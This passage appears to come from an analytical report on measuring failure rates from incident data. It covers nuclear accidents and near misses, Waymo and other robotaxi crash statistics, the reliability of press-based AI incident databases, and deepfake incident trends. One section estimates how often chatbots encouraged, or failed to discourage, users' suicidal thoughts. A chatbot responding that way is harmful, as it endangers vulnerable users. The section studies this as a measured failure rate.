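Four core melts are too few to show whether the industry was learning from experience, so Rose and Sweeting also analysed lesser events. Member states must report incidents above a certain level to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency keeps the reports public for only twelve months, so Rose and Sweeting used two unofficial lists. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had compiled 99 events that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The Guardian's list supplied 16 events at level 2 or above on the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident.

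Their basic model is

rate = αe^(−βN)

where N is the number of reactor-years accumulated worldwide and a positive β means that operators learned. For the Sovacool list they added a term that lets learning go faster in the early years. They estimated β at 5.4 per 100,000 reactor-years, with a standard error of 2.5, and chance alone would produce a result that far from zero about 3% of the time. The rate of events fell from 0.010 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. That is slow progress, because experience grew more than 150-fold over the same years. It works out at a cut of about 12% for each doubling of experience, compared with at least 23% for deaths per mile on American roads.

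On the Guardian list, β was 1.6 with a standard error of 5.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. In an earlier article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rose and Sweeting (2016) described the two analyses together as showing few or no learning effects. However, the 95% interval for the Guardian data runs from about −9 to 12, which includes both zero and the Sovacool estimate, so the two lists are consistent with each other. Sixteen events are too few to detect learning this slow. The result also depends on a single accident in 1957, after which the list has none for 19 years. Leaving that accident out makes the estimated rate rise over time instead of fall.

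Both lists are incomplete. The Sovacool list has 54 events in the United States, more than three times as many as the rate in other countries would imply, and Rose and Sweeting can't tell whether American plants had more incidents or only more publicity. If reporting became more thorough over the decades, the true improvement was larger than the measured one.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, 2016) tried to reduce this problem with more data and a higher threshold. They collected 216 events from 1952 to 2014, including some at fuel factories and waste sites, and concentrated on the 104 that cost at least $20 million in 2013 prices. Events that expensive are harder to overlook. The cost includes damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. The yearly number of these events per reactor fell substantially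 from the 1960s and dropped again after Chernobyl. Since the late 1980s it has stayed near 0.003, or a little over one event a year for the 388 reactors they assume. The improvement appears to have stopped long before 2014, which a single exponential curve like Rose and Sweeting's can't show.

Near misses provide a third kind of evidence, and a larger sample. An official review of the Reactor Safety Study recommended in 1978 that analysts study them, and the American regulator began a programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For each near miss, the analyst estimates the chance that it would have ended in core damage. Then

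estimated rate = sum of these chances / reactor-years

If reactors have 100 near misses in 1,000 reactor-years, and each near miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the expected number of core-damage accidents is 0.1, or one per 10,000 reactor-years.

With this method, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues found that the American accident rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. The regulator estimated one accident per 430 reactor-years for 1969–79. The recent rate is below one per 10,000 reactor-years and perhaps as low as one per 100,000, roughly in line with built-up estimates for those plants. At one per 10,000, the 25-year forecast for 443 reactors would fall from three meltdowns to about one.

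The agreement with the built-up figures is partly circular, because the chance assigned to each near miss comes from the same kind of model. One of the paper's authors also works at the Leibstadt plant. The hundredfold fall is more convincing than the estimated rate itself, because the models would have to misjudge early and late near misses very differently to produce it by mistake. The method may still miss rare natural disasters. Western Europe's rate since Three Mile Island is similar to the American one, but the historical estimate for Eastern Europe is about five times higher, even without Chernobyl.

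### Smaller typical losses and a heavy tail

The cost of accidents changed differently from their frequency. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette report in the final version of their larger study (2017) that the median cost of events above $20 million fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island. Yet Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other events combined. Fukushima cost about $166 billion and Three Mile Island about $10 billion. *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016) lists several others at $1–2 billion.

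For events after 1980, a Pareto distribution fits the costs well. The share of events that cost more than x million dollars is

share above x = (20 / x)^α

with α between 0.5 and 0.6. At α = 0.55, doubling the cost reduces the share by only about a third. Combining this with 0.003 events per reactor-year and 388 reactors gives:

| Cost above | Share of events | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
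| $100 million | 41% | 2 years |
| $1 billion | 12% | 7 years |
| $10 billion (Three Mile Island) | 3.3% | 26 years |
| $166 billion (Fukushima) | 0.7% | 120 years |

Wheatley and colleagues use a range of models to estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, and of one like Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years.

When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average. Events ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step up in cost adds more to the expected loss than the step below it. Any estimate of expected harm therefore depends on the maximum cost the analyst assumes, and past accidents don't establish what that maximum is. In the 2015 preprint, the average yearly loss for the world is about $1.5 billion if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and about $5.5 billion if an accident could be ten times worse.

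The largest accidents may also be what Wheatley and colleagues call "dragon kings", outliers too large for even the heavy-tailed curve that fits the rest. The evidence is clearest for radiation. They score a release of R terabecquerels as M = log₁₀(20R), so each one-point increase means a tenfold larger release. Four accidents score between 7 and 8, and no other event scores above 5. This gap suggests that releases that pass some point run out of control and become hundreds of times larger. A model with a separate group for the four outliers fits better than a single curve (p = 0.04), though it relies on only 15 events. The evidence for costs is weak, with p-values of around 0.1.

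Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island reduced moderate accidents but not extreme ones. Alternatively, plants may have reported more small events after 1979, which would lower the median without any change in safety. The industry also accumulated most of its reactor-years after 1980, so it had more opportunities for a rare disaster then. The data still show that a fall in the number of ordinary accidents, or in their typical cost, is poor evidence that disasters have become rarer.

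A heavy tail doesn't by itself make nuclear power more harmful than its alternatives. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues assume one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, at an average cost of $100 billion. The expected loss is then $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the comparable cost of fossil fuels. For 388 reactors, that adds up to almost $4 billion a year, which is within the range in the preprint but sounds more alarming than the same loss expressed per kilowatt-hour. The actual loss is far smaller in most years, but when a disaster happens, one country bears nearly all of the loss.

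### Are such accidents inevitable?

After Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to have severe accidents however well people run them. His 1984 book *Normal Accidents* attributes this to a combination of two properties. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. Perrow thought that nuclear plants have both properties.

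Three Mile Island fits Perrow's description. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The operators believed that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, which was reasonable given what they could see. In Perrow's view, adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He also thought that these systems need two kinds of management that no organisation could combine. Tight coupling requires strict central control because there is no time to debate, while complexity requires people on the spot to improvise because nobody at the centre can foresee the problem.

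Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin replied that some organisations do. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, which were all complex and tightly coupled but had very few serious accidents. On a carrier, a strict hierarchy runs routine work, but in a crisis authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even junior sailors can halt a landing. These organisations also train constantly, keep backups, and reward people who report their own mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan later compared the two theories using near misses with American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's.

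The accident statistics show a weakness in each theory. Perrow calls accidents inevitable but gives no rate, so he could mean once in ten years or once in ten thousand. The hundredfold fall in the American near-miss estimate suggests that complex, tightly coupled plants can become much safer, even if their risk never reaches zero. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, but a good record at a single plant is very little evidence about core melts. A plant with two reactors that run for 30 years without a melt has 60 reactor-years of experience. By the rule of three, that only rules out a rate above one in 20 reactor-years, which is far above the world average.

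Fukushima also fits Perrow's theory poorly, because a single external event caused the disaster and the danger was foreseeable. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque note that evidence of earlier waves above 10 metres in the area emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and that neither the operator nor the regulator acted on it. The same tsunami flooded the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant, but one of its four outside power lines survived and skilled operators prevented a meltdown.

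External causes may account for most of the remaining danger. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) analyses a large database of near misses with its own generic plant models and attributes 95% of the risk to factors outside the system. It calculates that new designs focused on these factors could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one per 300 years for the world's reactors. That interval is two to five times as long as the 60 to 150 years in the earlier study, but it is again a modelled prediction about reactors that do not yet have an operating record.

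## Self-driving cars: a failure rate with a known mileage

Self-driving cars have better accident data than any other kind of AI system. Since 2021 their operators have had to report crashes to NHTSA, including minor ones. California also requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes the distance its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million such miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

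In this section, a severe failure is a crash that kills or seriously injures at least one person. Deaths need to be analyzed separately because they are rare even with human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles.

### How many miles would settle the question of deaths

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. Human drivers then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three, solved for the distance, gives the number of miles without a death that would show this at 95% confidence:

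n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

The requirement is 275 million miles only if nobody dies. It rises to about 435 million miles after one death and about 580 million after two. A fleet would need to be much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Even with half the human death rate, it would have a 78% chance of at least one death over that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

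Waymo (2026) put its fleet's total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March. By June the total was between 271 and 275 million, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July and reached about 340 million by the end of October. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, and says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

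Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's reminder that the calculation also assumes that the system and the way it is used stay the same. Waymo has changed both. Its total combines several generations of software and hardware, and its cars have recently begun to use freeways.

### What Waymo's crashes show about injuries

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The counts below are derived from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the benchmark is exact.

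| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These counts include every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. Chance can't explain the difference, but Waymo supplied the data and designed the comparison. Its researchers also wrote the latest peer-reviewed version, a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles.

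The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used the descriptions in federal crash reports to identify the crashes that police would normally have recorded. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same four cities was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Based on the count of 64, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 60% to 76%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own analysis.

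The IIHS result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the four-city average. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. The IIHS did its analysis independently but relied on Waymo for crash reports and mileage.

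The reduction in injuries looks larger than the difference in driving partly because Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit these cities.

Second, robotaxis are often empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that driverless cars were unoccupied in 52% of their crashes. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Scaling Waymo's injury count by the same ratio (44 to 28) would raise it from 183 to about 285. With both adjustments, the reduction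 would still be about 60%. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average covers drunk drivers, reckless drivers and people in old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the gap. No comparable figures exist for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

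### Which crashes remain

Driverless cars have avoided some kinds of crash much better than others. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

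Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those in the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Better software can do little to stop other drivers from running into a car that has stopped at a red light.

Waymo's injury rate shows no clear learning curve. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo reported 82% fewer at about 170 million miles and again at 271 million, 38 times the original mileage. If the crash rate had fallen with the square root of cumulative use, as failures did in some of the older records, the reduction would now be about 97%. The early figure is based on only a handful of crashes, and both the benchmark and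 the cities have changed since. Even so, most of the advantage over human drivers seems to have been present from the start of driverless service. This may be partly because Waymo had already spent years improving its cars in simulation and with safety drivers at the wheel, and driverless mileage doesn't include that experience.

Waymo's severe crashes may have become rarer over time. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer of them than for human drivers over the first 56.7 million miles, which corresponds to about two crashes. The next 215 million miles added only one more. But if the rate had never changed, at least two of the three crashes would still have fallen in the first 56.7 million miles about 11% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain.

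### Why the injury record doesn't settle the death rate

Waymo's severe category combines deaths with serious injuries, so its three severe crashes could include zero to three fatal ones. Three fatal crashes would be a rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national death rate. The two rates are not quite comparable, because Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes. By that method, a crash between two human-driven cars would count twice, making the comparable human rate higher. A 95% reduction in severe crashes is therefore consistent with either a very low death rate or one not far from average.

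The count of three could also be too low. Waymo requests police reports only for crashes listed as serious or fatal in its own filings, and counts a crash only if the police report lists it that way too. Crashes in the human benchmark don't have to meet both conditions. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if the police report has not arrived, so severe crashes late in the period are the most likely to be missing from the count.

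Deaths may not fall as much as injuries, because the crashes that remain differ from typical human ones. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from June 2026 in which an SUV travelling at high speed hit a Waymo car stopped at a red light in Scottsdale, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If most of the remaining severe crashes are high-speed ones caused by other people, a larger share of them could be fatal.

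Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some evidence that the software would prevent deaths. But the simulation uses only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make.

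Crash rates don't count dangerous mistakes that end without a crash. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, though no collision had occurred. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a federal inquiry, opened on 6 November 2026 and covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair worked. NHTSA says most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said the new software was fully in place.

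### Tesla and the other operators

No comparable rate exists for any other robotaxi company. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles (ConsumerAffairs, 2026), and neither Tesla nor Amazon's Zoox publishes its mileage (Hughes, 2026, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*). Ten injury crashes would be fewer than human drivers would have over 20 million miles, but almost three times as many as they would have over one million.

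Jang analyzed the other companies' reports without knowing their mileage by comparing the share of crashes of each type. He had a language model sort the federal reports into standard categories and compared them with a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes were a smaller share of self-driving crashes than of human crashes, between a fifth and a little over half as large. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the share was between a quarter and a half as large. This fits Waymo's figures, but a company could have a normal mix of crashes and still crash far too often.

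The method also depends heavily on Waymo's data. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, described its driverless cars in the reports as having a remote operator, so selecting only the reports that list no operator gives 455 Waymo crashes and one other. A wider definition adds 120 crashes from other companies. For these, Jang could estimate only the ratio of crashes in which the driverless car ran into the vehicle in front to crashes in which it was hit. That ratio was 0.14 (interval 0 to 0.45), compared with 1 for human drivers.

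### Press reports tested against mandatory ones

For most AI systems, the only public record of failures comes from the press. In California, such a record can be checked for self-driving cars, because companies must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Abraham and colleagues compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database with these mandatory reports, month by month.

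The monthly press and official counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, so the press count accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the official one. Shifting the press series by two months to allow for late coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. The database listed zero to four incidents a month, while the official record had as many as 22 collisions in a month.

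Abraham and colleagues also wanted to know whether the press record could at least identify the stage that a type of incident had reached. The six phases listed earlier, which they borrowed from the surveillance of infectious diseases, depend on how the number of incidents changes relative to use:

| Phase | What defines it | Months in the press record, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | 73 |
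| Rare occurrence | A few scattered incidents, very low rate | 0 |
| Rapid expansion | Incidents grow faster than use | 16 |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high rate | 13 |
| Endemic and mitigated | A lower rate and milder harm | 26 |
| Rare and mitigated | Few and mild incidents | 0 |

The classification is meant to help decide how to respond to incidents. A rare type might need only monitoring, whereas rapid expansion might justify an investigation or mandatory reporting. It used monthly counts instead of rates because mileage was available for only part of the period. Each month's phase depended on how far its count was from the average and whether the count was rising. The average was only about 0.6 incidents a month, so even one incident put a month above average, and no month could qualify as rare.

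Applied separately to the press and official records, the rules chose the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, expresses the excess as a share of the largest excess possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none beyond chance. The press record was therefore almost useless for identifying the phase.

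Dividing incidents by mileage shows no clear trend. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while self-driving cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The fitted rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, which would roughly halve it over the four years. But the p-value was 0.274, so the data are also compatible with no change or a modest rise. The incident count also includes incidents outside California, while the mileage covers only California.

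Abraham and colleagues found an upward trend when they weighted incidents by severity (p = 0.078), but their severity scale doesn't measure physical harm. No incident received the highest rating, even among those known to have involved deaths. Only three received the second-highest, and one of them concerned allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software. The trend is therefore weak evidence that incidents became more newsworthy and hardly any evidence that crashes became more dangerous.

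Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should determine the phase, with the statistics as one input. They worked out from the press reports alone when Waymo and Cruise entered California's streets and when Cruise left, and these dates match real changes in the number of cars on the road. The result is promising, though they already knew what had happened.

### How one crash can change both miles and rate

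In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped testing within nine days, several states began investigations, and other companies cut back. If Uber's cars had driven three million miles by then, the 95% interval for their death rate would be about 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles. The lower end is no higher than the rate for human drivers, so one death was not enough to prove that the cars were unusually dangerous. The suspension also stopped the driving that would have narrowed the interval.

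Cruise's driverless record was similarly short. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) covers about 750,000 of its driverless miles in San Francisco. At Waymo's current benchmark for the city, human drivers would have had about 0.3 severe crashes over that distance, so having no severe crashes would have been only weak evidence of safety. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suspended its service that month and later left the robotaxi business.

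Cruise's reported collisions in California fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. Press coverage increased because journalists were writing about the crash. Neither change measures how safely the remaining cars drove.

The industry's failure rate can also change when one operator leaves. Suppose two companies each drive half a million miles a month, and one has four crashes while the other has eight. Their combined rate is 12 crashes per million miles. If the company with eight crashes stops driving, monthly crashes fall by two thirds and the rate falls by a third, to eight per million miles, even though no car has become safer.

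Authorities and companies could react this quickly because passengers could return to human drivers and because each fleet had a single, identifiable operator, unlike the deepfakes that Abraham and colleagues also studied. Airlines, by contrast, kept flying the 737 MAX after its first crash. Today's statistics therefore mainly describe Waymo, the company that stayed on the road. Its 271 million miles are good evidence about its own cars on city streets, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a new company puts driverless cars into service.

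## Chatbots and deepfakes: incident counts set against use

No public register records how many chatbot conversations take place or how many do harm, though the companies that run chatbots publish a few figures on both. Deepfakes are images, video or audio faked with software to show a real person. Even company figures are mostly missing for them, because much of the software is free and anyone can run it at home. Outsiders therefore rely on databases of news reports. For self-driving cars, such a database agreed hardly better than chance with California's mandatory crash reports. Chatbots and deepfakes have no comparable mandatory record for checking news reports.

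In this section, a severe failure is one that contributes to a death or costs at least $1 million. The counts below have no such threshold, so they mainly measure ordinary failures. The evidence on severe failures comes from individual cases.

### How a failure gets into a database

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, more than four fifths of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit a case when they happen to read about one. Editors check whether it describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and group reports of the same event. By mid-2026, the database held 1,460 incidents.

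The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is automated. A language model sorts groups of related articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. By mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The software compares articles only within a moving four-day window, so later coverage of an old case can become a new entry. If newspapers report a death in one month, a lawsuit over it in the next and a settlement a year later, the monitor may count three incidents.

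The choice of database can greatly change an incident count. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC register and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor supplied 24 times as many cases as the AI Incident Database, although it holds only about six times as many incidents overall. Part of the gap may come from removing duplicates, since an event that appeared in several databases was counted under only one of them.

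Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a failure and its entry in an incident database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognise AI as the cause. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If half of the cases that reach each step get through it, 1.6% of failures enter the database. If 60% get through each step, 4.7% do. A modest improvement at every step can therefore nearly triple the count while the number of failures stays the same.

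The steps also make some cases more likely to be included than others. If a chatbot shocks an American user and the exchange goes viral, the case will very probably be included. A case in which a credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English will probably be missed, because no single victim can afford to pursue it and no journalist hears of it.

### A count that more than doubled in two years

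The Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, takes its incident counts from the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) quotes the Index's figures of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, which are yearly increases of 56% and 55%. Chance would typically shift a count of 362 by about 19, so the growth in recorded incidents is too large to be due to chance.

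The 2026 figure will not be known until the year is over, but the database's growth gives a rough idea. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,256 incidents in November 2025. By mid-2026 it had 204 more. That is roughly the pace of 2025, although editors also add older cases, so some of the 204 happened earlier.

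Williams and Scurrell think the yearly counts are severe underestimates, and they take the rise as a sign that companies deploy AI faster than anyone can check its safety. They are very likely right that the counts are too low, but people also used AI much more in 2025 than in 2023, and the counts are not adjusted for that.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate how dangerous chatbots are from how much people use them, for one kind of failure. They considered conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

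| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harmful conversations increased by two thirds, but relevant conversations increased so much faster that the harmful share fell by almost half.

No company publishes either total, so both are estimates. OpenAI's ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, about 18% of them in the United States. OpenAI received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main AI services. Scaling up to include the other services gives about 34 million weekly American users of any chatbot at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI says that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning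 or intent. Applying that percentage to every week and every provider gives the totals of 4 million and 12 million.

The harmful share comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from the published results that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of test conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these percentages to every chatbot.

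The 60% share for 2024 is therefore an assumption and does not depend on the number of users. The fall to 33% comes entirely from two improvements at one company in the last five months of 2025. An error in the 0.15% figure would not affect the share, because it would change the estimated numbers of harmful and relevant conversations by the same factor.

Other providers may not have improved at the same time. If they had 35% of the conversations and their harmful share stayed at 60%, the overall harmful share for 2025 would be about 43%, and the number of harmful conversations would be 5.1 million instead of 4 million. Harm per use would still have fallen, but by 17 percentage points instead of 27.

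The test results may also differ from how chatbots behave in real use. OpenAI ran the tests on conversations it describes as challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. But models can get worse as a conversation gets longer, and the suicides in the news often followed thousands of messages. OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, so the figure for the first months of 2024 is a guess. All these numbers count responses, and nobody knows how many led to an injury or a death.

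On these assumptions, harm was higher in 2025 as a whole, but the yearly totals also don't show that it had fallen sharply by December. Interpolated month by month, the same inputs imply about 650,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 but only about 125,000 in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many American users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and a reversal within the same period.

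To express their uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each estimate of relevant conversations by a factor of 1.5, and then drew random values accordingly. Draws in which harm per use fell while use grew received 58.6% of the weight, and draws in which harm per use rose received 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% went to draws with no clear result, for instance because one of the trends was almost flat. Among the draws with a clear result, about six in seven showed a fall.

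These weights are rough because the factors behind them are rough judgements. The simulation also varies the four totals independently, although each harm total is a number of conversations multiplied by a test result. It has no separate term for the largest doubt, which is whether OpenAI's tests describe real conversations at every company.

The incident databases provide little evidence on this question. A search of the OECD monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. If the rate had not changed, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 60% of the time. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that each described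 a whole class of conversations. One of these entries was based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

### Deepfakes and the search for a measure of use

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. The database recorded fewer than one deepfake incident every three months until early 2022, and then an average of 6.5 a month, with the steepest rise in 2023.

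More people were making deepfakes by then, and more journalists were writing about them. To allow for both, they fitted a model of the expected count:

expected incidents = exposure × e^(a + b × time + c × time² + d × media attention)

They measured media attention by Google searches for the word "deepfake". They measured exposure by stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star the projects they like. Their index adds up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halves the weight of each star every 24 months. The "excess risk" in a month is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected incidents.

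An algorithm that searches for sudden changes in the average found the main break in March 2022. Over the following 43 months, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean for the whole period. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the risk from deepfakes moved from dormancy to a lasting high level, a phase they call endemic and unmitigated, and has not come back down. However, when they grouped months by their individual risk and trend, 13 of the 43 fell into low-risk groups.

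The measure of use, GitHub stars, is the weakest part of the analysis. A star takes one click and shows that a programmer found a project interesting, not that anyone ran the software. People who make deepfakes with a commercial app may never visit GitHub. If use grows faster than stars, growth in use will look like growth in danger. Suppose incidents increase sixfold while stars double and use grows tenfold. Incidents per star would triple even though incidents per use fell by 40%.

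The time terms in the formula let the expected count rise or fall smoothly over the years, so the expected count already includes much of any steady change in the danger of each use. The excess measures how far a month departs from that smooth curve. A lasting positive excess therefore doesn't show how dangerous deepfakes are now compared with 2017, even if the stars measured use perfectly.

The date of the break also depends on the settings. When Abraham and colleagues reran the analysis with different half-lives for the stars, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. A version that allowed more breaks put the big jump in January 2023. In that version, the excess returned almost to its long-run average from February 2025, although the database then recorded 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate so far. Stars had increased so much that incidents per star were no longer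 unusual. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become safer per use or the index had grown faster than the incidents. The claim that there was no recovery in 43 months holds only if we treat all 43 as a single period.

They link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but give no release dates. Both appear to have reached GitHub in 2023, Roop in the spring and FaceFusion in the summer. If so, the tools came out more than a year after the break in March 2022 and can't have caused it, though they may have contributed to later incidents.

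Abraham and colleagues also looked for effects of 22 laws, company policies and other events by comparing the three months before each with the three months after. The clearest improvement followed a TikTok policy change in August 2020. But the database then had only about one deepfake incident per three-month window, so one incident more or fewer could explain the improvement. They detected no improvement after the EU's AI Act took effect in 2024.

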